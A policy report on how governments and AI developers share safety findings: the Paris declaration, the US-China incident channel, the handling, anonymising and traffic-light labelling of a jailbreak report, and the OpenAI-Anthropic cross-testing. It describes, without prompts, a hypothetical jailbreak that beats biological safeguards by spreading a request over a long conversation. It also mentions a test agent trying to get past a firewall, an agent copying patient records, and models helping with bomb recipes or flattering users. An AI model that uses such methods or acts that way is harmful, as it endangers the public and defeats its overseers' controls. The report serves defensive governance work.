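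The Commission has offered something weaker. It said in 2025 that it might treat commitments under the code as a reason to reduce a fine. It also said that during the first year, which has now ended, it would regard signatories who had not yet fulfilled all their commitments as acting in good faith.

### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's platform, the AI Verify Foundation, is aimed at businesses that build products on other companies' models. The government's media and technology regulator set it up in 2023 as a non-profit subsidiary, and it develops free testing tools with its corporate members. In February 2025 the foundation began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it.

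The foundation published four main lessons that May:

- Decide what matters in the particular product. A tool that summarises hospital records needs a test for missed diagnoses more than a test for rude language.
- Do not expect suitable test data to exist. Participants often had to create realistic cases themselves, including rare and hostile ones.
- Test the steps inside a product as well as its final answer. A chatbot may give a wrong answer because it fetched the wrong document, and a test of the answer alone won't reveal that.
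- Use AI models to score the answers, but have people check the scores.

These lessons contain nothing an attacker could use, so the foundation could publish them with case studies. The pilot also avoided much of the rivalry in the Frontier Model Forum, because a bank and a hospital lose little by helping each other test chatbots. In July 2025 Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

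Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government agency that promotes information technology. It has published guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and it brings companies together in working groups to try out safety methods in fields such as healthcare and robotics. A 2025 law lets the Japanese government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but sets no fines. A Japanese company therefore risks less than it would in the EU, whether it tells officials about a problem or keeps quiet.

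### China

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments. An industry alliance closely tied to a research institute under China's industry ministry hosted the commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, protect data and be more open about risks. Like the White House Accord, the commitments mostly concern what each company does internally.

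Knowledge passes more regularly through technical bodies. Company engineers, academics and officials draft standards together in TC260, a national committee that has also published a general framework on AI risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing universities and research institutes, appeared in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it has no powers of its own.

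Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the Chinese government, despite having so much power over companies, is often not well informed about their models. Oversight is split among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and others, and some of these agencies lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in research institutes that cannot demand access to unreleased models or their internal logs. For now, they write, the internet regulator and the planning commission have sent representatives into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

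Industry is proposing some rules itself. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that sorts models into three categories. Developers could publish "green" models in full. They would release "yellow" models in stages, with special access for vetted researchers, and hold back "red" models until a review is complete. The scheme matters more in China than it would in the United States, because many leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models. These developers can't see how people use or alter the downloaded models, so they have much less to report.

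Mandatory reporting can weaken trust, as China's rules for ordinary software show. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry passes these reports to bodies that include an arm of China's main intelligence service. Early reports can help a government warn the public, but the government can also use the flaws to attack others. A foreign company with engineers in China has to consider this risk before telling them about a jailbreak.

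### The network of institutes

National AI safety institutes share what they learn through a network that began at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The Logic reported that eleven governments agreed there to have their new institutes exchange information and research. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, separately promised to assess their models for severe risks. The network, which does not include China, first met in San Francisco that November.

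In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. The new name describes its work fairly well, since its main joint product so far has been knowledge about how to test. By July 2025 members had completed three exercises:

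| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned about method |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and use of several languages | Small differences in how testers set up a model can change its score, so they need to agree on the settings |
| Second exercise, published June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on harmful requests in ten languages | Prompts need adapting to local culture as well as translating, and people must check the scores that an AI judge gives |
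| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers must read the record of what an agent did, because the final result can hide unsafe steps |

These lessons are useful to a developer whose models are tested by several governments. Suppose testers in London report that a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and testers in Tokyo report 70%. The company could spend weeks improving its Japanese safeguards before learning that the Tokyo testers had allowed the model longer answers. If both teams had agreed on the same settings, the company would know that any difference came from the language.

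The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need permission or confidential information from any developer. The exercises show that governments can compare methods, but they are not evidence that one government would pass another a jailbreak it had received from a company in confidence. A few pairs of members have made closer arrangements. Australia and Canada agreed that their institutes would exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but this agreement also covers methods and research, not urgent warnings.

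### The Paris text

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together political leaders and AI executives, some by video, to sign a text that includes companies' promises on incident reporting. The French version is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government calls the text a declaration.

Counts of the signatories differ, and some of the differences may arise because the text is still open for signature. The French presidency counted seven companies at the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported that Canada's list had six governments,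 four civil-society groups and ten companies, the extra one being Japan's Sakana AI.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attended the meeting.

The promises vary in strength, and the firmest one on sharing concerns test results. Signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, testing tools and the results of stress tests. The repository could save small developers from having to invent their own tests. But the text does not define "non-sensitive" or give anyone the authority to decide what qualifies, so a company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive.

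Signatories are more cautious about incidents. They say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning, but on specifics they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about them between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. None of this comes with a host, budget or deadline, and Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement gives neither a timetable nor penalties.

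The scope is better than the commitment. It covers serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI systems, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The test agent that tried to get past a firewall would qualify, and the pathogen jailbreak probably would too.

Critics focused on enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. His objection is too sweeping for the repository, since companies already publish test results voluntarily and a common format would make them easier to compare. It is stronger for the incident promises, which require a company to report its own failures.

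As of early December, the repository and the cooperation mechanism are only plans, and much depends on whether an existing body takes on the work. The signatories recognise a role for the international network in making test results comparable, and British prime minister Andy Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's expertise.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced models, did not sign in Paris, but they have agreed to warn each other directly of AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue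 on AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). China's commerce ministry confirmed both and said the first session of the dialogue had already taken place and the next would be held before the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

The United States and China have agreed to build a channel, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it is working. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, but the result Bessent announced was about keeping humans involved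 in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It is unclear whether the promised November session took place.

The governments would also need to learn of incidents before they could notify each other. Suppose the agent that copied patient records had done so at a hospital in Shanghai, and its American developer noticed first. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law would require the developer to tell the US government. If developers reported 60% of such incidents and officials passed on 60% of those, the Chinese government would hear about only 36%. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious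 an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The choice matters to companies because the Shanghai incident would count under Triolo's trigger as soon as the agent got in, but might never count under Chan's, since the agent copied records and the hospital stayed open.

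Warning another government about an AI accident can also benefit the country that sends the warning. If an unreleased American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's systems during a test, and the Chinese government discovers the intrusion itself, it may assume the United States attacked and retaliate. The US government could reduce that risk by quickly explaining that a test went wrong. But the explanation would also tell a rival what the unreleased model can do, and perhaps how it got in. A developer would worry about that before sending its own government a full report. For serious accidents, the two governments could limit an alert to the time, the systems affected and how to stop the agent, which would help the hospital without describing the model.

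## How a submitted report is checked, anonymised and passed on

Sharing platforms routinely decide how much of a warning to pass on. A host can handle each report in seven steps: receive it, validate it, remove identifying details, grade its severity, label it for onward sharing, specify its permitted uses, and give the sender feedback. No platform for frontier AI appears to have published its full procedure, but hosts in cybersecurity have done similar work for decades.

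Suppose the company that found the pathogen jailbreak reports it to a platform that has six member developers and is hosted by a small independent organisation. The company's testers had noticed that the model's safeguards missed a forbidden request when they spread it over a long conversation.

### Intake

Testers and lawyers at the organisation that found the flaw decide what to send, and the platform's host decides whether the report is within scope. Shortening the submission form makes busy engineers more likely to complete it, but may leave out details the host needs to reproduce the flaw.

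CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025 is a public model for a reporting form. CISA wrote it for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry and other governments, and all the sharing it describes is voluntary. Its checklist covers what happened, how the partner noticed it, which AI systems it affected, the technical evidence, the harm, and the response so far. The partner can also mark how widely the information may be shared. CISA commits to analysing what it receives, coordinating with other partners and warning organisations at risk.

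The finder could borrow these headings but not the channel, since the playbook excludes risks to human life. Its report to the six-member platform might read:

| Field | What the finder writes |
|---|---|
| What happened | Safeguards against biological misuse fail in long conversations |
| How the company noticed | Internal testing |
| Affected systems | The current public model and the one before it |
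| Technical evidence | Prompts available on request; they work in about 20% of attempts |
| Harm | No known misuse; a company biologist judged some of the answers accurate |
| Response so far | Temporary filter in place, full repair expected in three weeks |
| Onward sharing | Members only |

The report deliberately leaves out the model's answers about the pathogen, because the host needs to know that they were accurate but doesn't need a copy of them.

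CISA does not appear to have withdrawn or replaced the playbook, though it is unclear how many companies still use it. The agency was still arranging voluntary sharing in May 2026, when Cohesity, a data security company, announced a partnership with it to exchange threat alerts and malware analysis. The announcement did not mention JCDC or the playbook. The playbook relies on the 2015 Act's liability protections, which are about to expire. CISA has roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. The agency may therefore struggle to handle reports as it promised in the playbook.

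### Validation

An analyst at the host then checks whether the flaw is real. Language models don't answer the same way every time, so she needs the prompts, the model version, its settings and the success rate. If a jailbreak works in 20% of attempts, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time, and she might wrongly dismiss the report. With 20 attempts, the chance that they all fail drops to about 1%.

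The person checking the report also has to find out whether the model's answers are dangerous. A model can give fluent instructions that would fail in any laboratory, and most engineers couldn't tell. So a biologist has to read the answers, preferably on the finder's premises so that no copy leaves the building.

Finally, the analyst tries the prompts on the other five members' public models. Members would have to agree to this testing when they join. If the jailbreak works on four of the models, those four members need to act quickly and the fifth can wait. A host that can't run this test has to send the prompts to every member to learn who needs them.

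### Hiding the sender in a group of six

Once a report is validated, an editor at the host proposes what to cut to de-identify it, and the finder approves the edited version before anyone else reads it. Removing the company's name is easy, but the technical details can still identify the company.

Information theory measures in bits how much the details in a report reveal about its source. One bit halves the number of possible sources, so identifying one firm out of six takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. If the report mentions that the model remembers earlier conversations, and only three of the six firms offer that feature, that detail supplies one bit and leaves three candidates. If the report also mentions that a second model screens every answer, only one may remain.

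How many details it takes to identify a report's sender depends on how the details overlap. If there are six firms, and each detail is true of the sender and two others at random, then two details identify the sender 30% of the time, three details 69% and four details 87%. In a group of 600 firms, three details that are each true of half the firms would still leave about 75 candidates.

Members can often identify the sender more accurately than these figures suggest. A recipient can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates instead of six. Some firms also report more than others. If one firm sends half of all reports, someone who always guesses that firm will be right half the time without reading the reports. Timing helps too, since a rival may have noticed that the sender's model began refusing certain long conversations the week before.

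Engineers often need the details that identify the sender. For example, if a jailbreak works only because the model remembers earlier conversations, a rival has to know that to fix its own memory feature. Each way of hiding these details therefore makes the report less useful.

A neutral custodian, such as NASA in American aviation, knows who sent each report but tells nobody. It can ask the sender questions, which the host of an anonymous drop box cannot do. But it adds a step before each warning is passed on, needs its own experts, and cannot stop a reader from recognising a rival's system from the description.

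Delay makes it harder to connect a report with a product launch or a visible repair. A host could hold reports for three months and release them in a batch, but until then other members' models would remain open to any jailbreak that the reports describe. Delay therefore suits reports about the lessons of a near miss much better than reports of a working attack.

The host can also pool similar reports into a single description. If three of the six firms contributed to it, a reader who accuses one firm at random has an even chance of being right. But the host has to wait until three firms have reported the fault, and the combined description leaves out the details specific to each case.

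Aggregate statistics conceal the most about individual reports. Members might learn only that safeguards had failed in long conversations at four of the six firms, which is useful for deciding what to study but not for repairing a model. In a small group, even totals can reveal which firm a report came from. If the host reports three firms out of six in spring, a seventh joins in summer, and the autumn figure is four out of seven, everyone will suspect that the newcomer's safeguards failed.

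For the pathogen jailbreak, the best compromise is probably to tell each vulnerable firm only how its own model failed, as British government testers can. The custodian already has those results from validation. Recipients might still guess the sender from the timing, but they would have no technical description to compare with a rival's product.

### Grading and volume

Host staff next decide how urgent the report is. They weigh how much harm the answers could do, how many members' models are vulnerable, and how much skill an attacker would need. The finder can suggest a grade, but staff should make the final decision because the finder may play down an embarrassing flaw. Grading also fails when staff call almost everything urgent to avoid blame.

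A host that receives too many trivial reports can miss the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes low-value noise as information that arrives without context, prioritisation or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. For example, a host might get 500 reports a month, of which 10 are serious. If its first reader flags nine of the 10 and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 490, colleagues have 58 reports to investigate, of which only nine are serious. If members had sent only their 100 most important reports, including the same 10, the reader would have flagged 18 at the same rates, and half would have been serious.

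If a first reading takes half an hour and a full investigation takes two working days, 500 reports need about 1,180 hours of work a month, or roughly eight full-time staff. The 100 reports need about 340 hours, or a little over two staff. A host with three staff could handle 100 reports properly. With 500, it would have to skip checks or let a backlog grow, and the pathogen jailbreak might sit in that backlog for weeks.

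The Forum advises institutions to match their response staff to the number and severity of the incidents they expect. That is hard when AI models are finding many of the flaws. In May 2026 Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said of newly discovered software vulnerabilities that "we're just not going to be able to keep up using traditional mechanisms", as quoted in Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026).

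Merging duplicate reports reduces the load, as Gold Eagle's staff do with software flaws. Two reports of the same software flaw usually lead to the same piece of code, but a jailbreak can't be traced this way. One tester might pose as a novelist and another as a schoolteacher, and both might succeed because the safeguard checks each message separately. In practice, the host can tell whether two jailbreaks share a flaw by checking whether a repair for one also stops the other. Until a repair exists, the host can only link the two reports provisionally, because merging them too early could leave a second flaw unrepaired.

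When the host merges reports, it should still record how many firms sent them independently, since five reports from one firm may all come from one enthusiastic tester.

Triage also requires engineers who can run the models, a coordinator who knows whom to contact at each member company, and specialists in each type of danger the platform covers. A host that receives five biology reports a year doesn't have enough work for a full-time biologist, so it will probably have to pay one to be on call or borrow one from a government laboratory. Borrowing one from a member company would be cheaper, but would give that company an early look at flaws in its rivals' models.

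### Traffic lights

The finder then decides how far the report may travel. Cybersecurity teams mark this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels they have used in some form for about two decades. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published the current version in August 2022. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) sets out how the labels work inside a formal sharing group, and the pathogen report would reach very different people under each:

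| Label | Who may receive the information | Who could see the pathogen report |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | The analyst who took the finder's call, and nobody else at the host |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the receiving organisation who need to know | The host's staff, and the other five developers only if the finder agrees |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the receiving organisation and among its clients | The host's staff, safety teams at all six developers, and possibly some of their clients |
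| GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Developers outside the platform and security specialists in general |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Everyone, including attackers |

If the finder sends the group a report marked AMBER, the group's managers may forward it to the members. If the report is marked AMBER+STRICT, the managers must first ask the finder for permission, so an urgent report could wait all weekend for a reply. Ordinary members may not forward either kind of report to one another, but two firms that both received the same report may discuss it freely.

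CISA defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and it isn't obvious whether that includes a hospital that rents a chatbot from one of the AI developers. The finder can settle the question by adding its own restriction to the report, such as "AMBER, biological safety teams only, not for clients". FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to follow such restrictions.

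A recipient that passes AMBER information to a client should change the label to AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass the information to its own clients, who could do the same, and it would soon spread as widely as if the finder had chosen GREEN.

Two of the protocol's defaults are risky for sharing a dangerous jailbreak. If a source marks something GREEN without naming a community, recipients may assume it means everyone in cyber defence. That is far too many people, and it leaves out the biosecurity officials who would want to know. Also, if a speaker gives no label, listeners should treat the information as CLEAR. So if an engineer describes the jailbreak on a conference call and forgets to label it, everyone on the call is allowed to repeat it publicly.

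A developer that receives the report as AMBER+STRICT can protect the hospital by repairing its own model, without telling the hospital anything. But the label doesn't hide who sent the report. When participants discuss the report in a meeting, the host can also apply the Chatham House Rule, under which they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

The labels are not legally binding, and they don't override disclosure laws or set rules for encryption. A platform that wants to enforce them needs a contract with its members.

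### What trusted members should not receive

Even if every member follows the labels, each extra copy of a dangerous finding adds some risk. If each person who holds the prompts has a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, through carelessness, theft or malice, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 holders and 63% with 100. The host therefore has to decide who needs which part of the report.

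The warning that safeguards fail in long conversations is the least dangerous part of the report. Developers can use it to decide where to look, though it would also give attackers a hint if it leaked. Engineers can use the exact prompts to reproduce the failure, but anyone else could use them to exploit it. Engineers can fix the failure without the model's answers about the pathogen, which are the most dangerous part because they would still help an attacker after every developer had repaired its model.

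A sensible plan would be to send the warning to all five safety teams, send the prompts to two named engineers at each of the four vulnerable companies, and share the answers with no one. Eight people at rival firms would then have the working attack. Because nobody can take back a prompt once a rival has read it, the finder and the host should agree on who receives what before anything goes out.

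The host could reduce the risk further by demonstrating the same trick on a harmless secret. It might instruct each model never to reveal an invented cake recipe, then write prompts that use the trick to extract it. Far more engineers could work with those prompts safely. But developers often protect biological topics with separate filters, so a fix that protects the recipe may not stop the original attack, and somebody would still have to test the fixed models against the original prompts.

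A store of working jailbreaks would tempt thieves, as Gold Eagle's unpatched flaws might. But if the host deletes the prompts once members have fixed their models, it can't check whether the same flaw returns in later ones. As a compromise, each company could keep the tests for its own models while the host stores only the general description.

A safety team that receives the warning without the prompts may misjudge the flaw, repair the wrong thing, or suspect the host of favouring its rivals. The host can reduce these risks by recording why it withheld the prompts, and by reconsidering if the team finds signs that its model is vulnerable after all.

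### Permitted use and feedback

The traffic-light label limits who sees the report, but not how they use it. An engineer entitled to read it could use it to help the sales department write an unflattering comparison with a rival. Platforms prevent this with rules on permitted use, such as the Forum's list of safety and security purposes. Members agree on the rules before any report arrives, and the host can advise on doubtful cases. The host could also give each firm a slightly different copy so that a leak could be traced to its source, but this would not detect misuse within a firm.

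The four vulnerable companies report back to the host on whether they reproduced the failure, when they repaired it and whether the suggested fix worked. The host removes their names and tells the finder, for instance, that the jailbreak worked on four other models and that the typical repair took nine days. If one company found that a simple filter failed but retraining worked, the finder may also learn that its own temporary filter is weaker than it thought.

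Recipients decide how much to send back, and they have reasons to send little, since admitting that the jailbreak worked reveals a weakness. Anonymity is also a problem again at this stage. If the host reports that all five other models were vulnerable, the finder knows the result for each of them. The host could instead say "most members", which protects the companies fairly well and still shows the finder's managers that the engineers' time was well spent. That will matter when the testers ask to send the next report.

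## How shared findings become common practice

Suppose the four companies vulnerable to the pathogen jailbreak have repaired their models, and the platform's host has learned how the repairs went. Perhaps a simple filter failed at all four, while a safeguard that checks the whole conversation worked at three. A seventh developer that has never heard of the jailbreak would benefit from knowing this, but first someone has to turn the engineers' experience into a practice that other developers can copy.

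### From one repair to a standard

The engineers first explain that their safeguard now reads the full conversation instead of each message separately. Other firms try the same change, and the host compares the results. Suppose the attack's success rate falls from 20% to 2% at three firms but only to 18% at the fourth, whose safeguard cannot process long texts. The comparison shows that the change depends on being able to process long texts, which the first firm could not have found alone.

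Staff at an industry body or standards agency can then draft guidance and ask for comments. Next, a few firms try the draft on real products and record any problems it causes, such as the model refusing students' harmless questions. If the trial goes well, the guidance can become a standard, which has to be precise enough for an auditor to tell whether a company meets it. For example, an auditor could check a rule such as "screen the full conversation, and repeat the test after every model update", whereas "monitor long conversations" is too vague to check.

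In practice the steps often happen out of order. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists the paper "Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations" from July 2024, when few developers had published a safety framework. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung feared that policymakers would overlook good practices unless somebody identified, refined, recommended and legitimated them in time for regulation. Regulating too early is also a risk, because it can oblige everyone to follow a practice that nobody has tested.

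### What "best" should mean

A practice can become common even if it doesn't work. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on gaps in safety testing. According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that a model's answers to isolated prompts, and how often it refuses them, can be a poor guide to what it does in real use. A model vulnerable to the pathogen jailbreak would easily pass a single-prompt test, because it refuses the direct question and gives way only over a long conversation. Six developers could all get perfect scores on that test and still be wrong about whether their models are safe.

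A practice should be called "best" only after someone has compared it with an alternative and measured a result that matters. For the conversation safeguard, testers would run the same attacks on several firms' models with and without it, including attacks its designers had never seen. They would also need far more attempts than it took to confirm the original flaw. If attacks on a repaired model still succeed 2% of the time, testers need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

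For the worst dangers, such as pandemics, nobody can compare two safety policies by measuring their final results. Testers have to use substitutes, like whether beginners do better at a harmless laboratory task with a model's help than without it. It is uncertain how well these substitutes predict real harm, so "current practice" would often be a more accurate label than "best practice".

### The Forum's brief on thresholds

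A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and managing severe risks from its models. It contains thresholds, which are points fixed in advance at which the company must look harder or add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published on 7 February, drew on experts within the Forum and in the wider safety and security community, whom it did not name. It compares four kinds of threshold:

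| Threshold | What triggers action | The Forum's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing power used to train the model | Easy to measure, but at best a first filter, because smaller models can also be dangerous |
| Risk | The estimated likelihood and size of harm | The most direct link to harm, but reliable estimates are not yet possible |
| Capability | A particular ability, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly, contagious pathogen | Easier to measure than risk, but can miss how people will use the system |
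| Outcome | Evidence that the model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to a defined catastrophe | A promising compromise |

The Forum favours capability thresholds as an effective compromise and reports that they are the most commonly used. Its reasons are sensible, but it does not compare how well firms with different kinds of threshold have managed their risks, so its brief does not show that capability thresholds are the best kind. It also leaves open how a company should decide that its model has crossed a threshold.

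The Forum's brief shows how fast an idea can spread, since its source for outcome thresholds was a policy that Meta had published four days earlier. The brief seems to have taken capability thresholds from the firms too, since developers were already using them when the Forum wrote it.

Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) claimed an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological danger. Such agreement is useful because, when two companies each report that a model is below the threshold, readers can compare the reports only if both mean the same threshold. But all six members could agree on a threshold that is too high. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published that June, acknowledges that best practices are still changing and is part of a series that uses lessons from early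 adopters.

### The brief on reporting biological tests

On 18 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a second kind of guidance, on how much developers should reveal about tests of their models' biological abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* came out of expert discussions that the Forum held, and reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms. It sorts information into three tiers:

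| Tier | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general method, main findings and limits of the study |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers and key vendors | Detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold |
| Private | Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Flaws in a particular model, training data and private test sets |

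A test's result can change how widely a detail should be shared, and so which tier it belongs in. For example, developers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the name would point attackers to an unfixed flaw that significantly increases biological risk.

Under this scheme, the prompts for the pathogen jailbreak would stay private until the developer fixed the flaw or a set time passed, such as 12 months. The trusted network could receive a general warning that did not identify the model or the method. The brief addresses a flaw in one model, so it is less clear whether a rival whose model has the same flaw should get the prompts, and the Forum's own exchange of jailbreaks depends on the answer.

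The contributors disagreed most visibly about elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. A team may find nothing in 10 hours of this work when a determined attacker would find a great deal in 500. Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough consensus, so the Forum put the methods in the middle tier. It suggested that developers could still publish how many hours they spent, so that readers could at least tell a serious test from a hasty one.

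The brief does not report whether any member follows the tiers. Outside researchers have since proposed a template for reporting chemical and biological tests, with a rubric for scoring how complete a developer's report is. Applying the rubric to every member's reports from before and after March 2025 would show whether reporting had changed, but not whether the Forum caused the change.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

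Companies can also compare practices without a platform. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They used the standard developer APIs, with some external filters relaxed so the tests could run. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and both published reports on 27 August.

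*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic mainly used an AI agent that invented difficult situations and held long conversations with the model under test. Another AI model then scored the conversations. The researchers looked for signs of misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, and found no extreme cases in either company's models. But when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with bomb recipes or plans for terrorist attacks, usually after a simple request. o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

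OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following their standing instructions when a user's demands conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Each company could see the tradeoff the other had made.

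The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the tests. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after the automatic grader's mistakes were taken into account. Anthropic had built its test set-up for Claude, and OpenAI's models struggled with the unfamiliar format for using software tools. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. A company that tests only its own models could easily overlook such a problem. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

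It is harder to show that the exercise changed anyone's practice. Anthropic said it had improved its testing tools, and OpenAI said the findings broadly matched its existing research priorities. Neither company mentioned copying a safeguard from the other when it set out its lessons. Both reported progress in newer models, but those models might have improved without the exercise.

The exercise did not become routine either. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it took so much organising. The work also grows quickly with the number of companies, since two developers testing each other need two sets of tests and six need 30. Soon after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The arrangement had no host or standing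 rules, so it depended on the two competitors staying on good terms.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly discussing a legally binding version. Each would test the other's commercial models without keeping the other's data, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described the deal as close, but Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that it was unfinished and its terms might change. The ban on keeping data would protect trade secrets, but depending on how the contract defines data, it could also stop testers from comparing answers from year to year.

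### Publishing the method instead

Anthropic suggested in its report that companies could reach more people by releasing their test materials openly, and it was already preparing to release several of its own. If there were six developers, each would publish its tests once instead of testing five rivals, and universities and small firms could use the tests too.

An early study of collaboration among AI laboratories, written when the Forum had only four members, reached the same conclusion. It ranked open publication first, mainly because anyone can use a published method. Work through an industry body came second, events third, and direct collaboration between companies last. The study made exceptions for methods that would help an attacker or that would also make models more capable and so speed up the race between developers.

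The study concluded that companies could share most safety practices with little risk. The low-risk practices included risk assessment, red-teaming, outside audits, incident reporting, background checks on staff, and dividing duties so that no single employee can release or leak a model. The study advised more care in sharing model evaluations, techniques for making models follow human intentions, and cybersecurity practices. These were the author's subjective judgements and were not entirely consistent, so the study's reasons are more useful than its ratings. The text lists incident reporting as low-risk, but the summary table gives it a high potential for harm. For cybersecurity, the text advises care, but the table gives a low potential for harm.

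A drawback of publishing a test is that developers can train their models to pass it. The Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that practitioners and policy analysts recommended keeping part of each test set private. They met in October 2024 at an online workshop that the Partnership held with MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test. Suppose a model answers 98% of the published questions safely but only 80% of similar hidden ones. The gap suggests that the developer trained the model for the test and that its safety score is too high.

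The workshop also recommended different tests for different companies. The firm that trains a model should test it broadly straight after the initial training, using standard questions and deliberate attacks. A company that adapts the model should test it again, because the changes can create new risks. A hospital supplier that builds it into a product should keep testing as the underlying model changes. This advice covers many more organisations than the Forum's briefs, but the Partnership's account does not name any company that changed its testing as a result.

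### How long shared practices last

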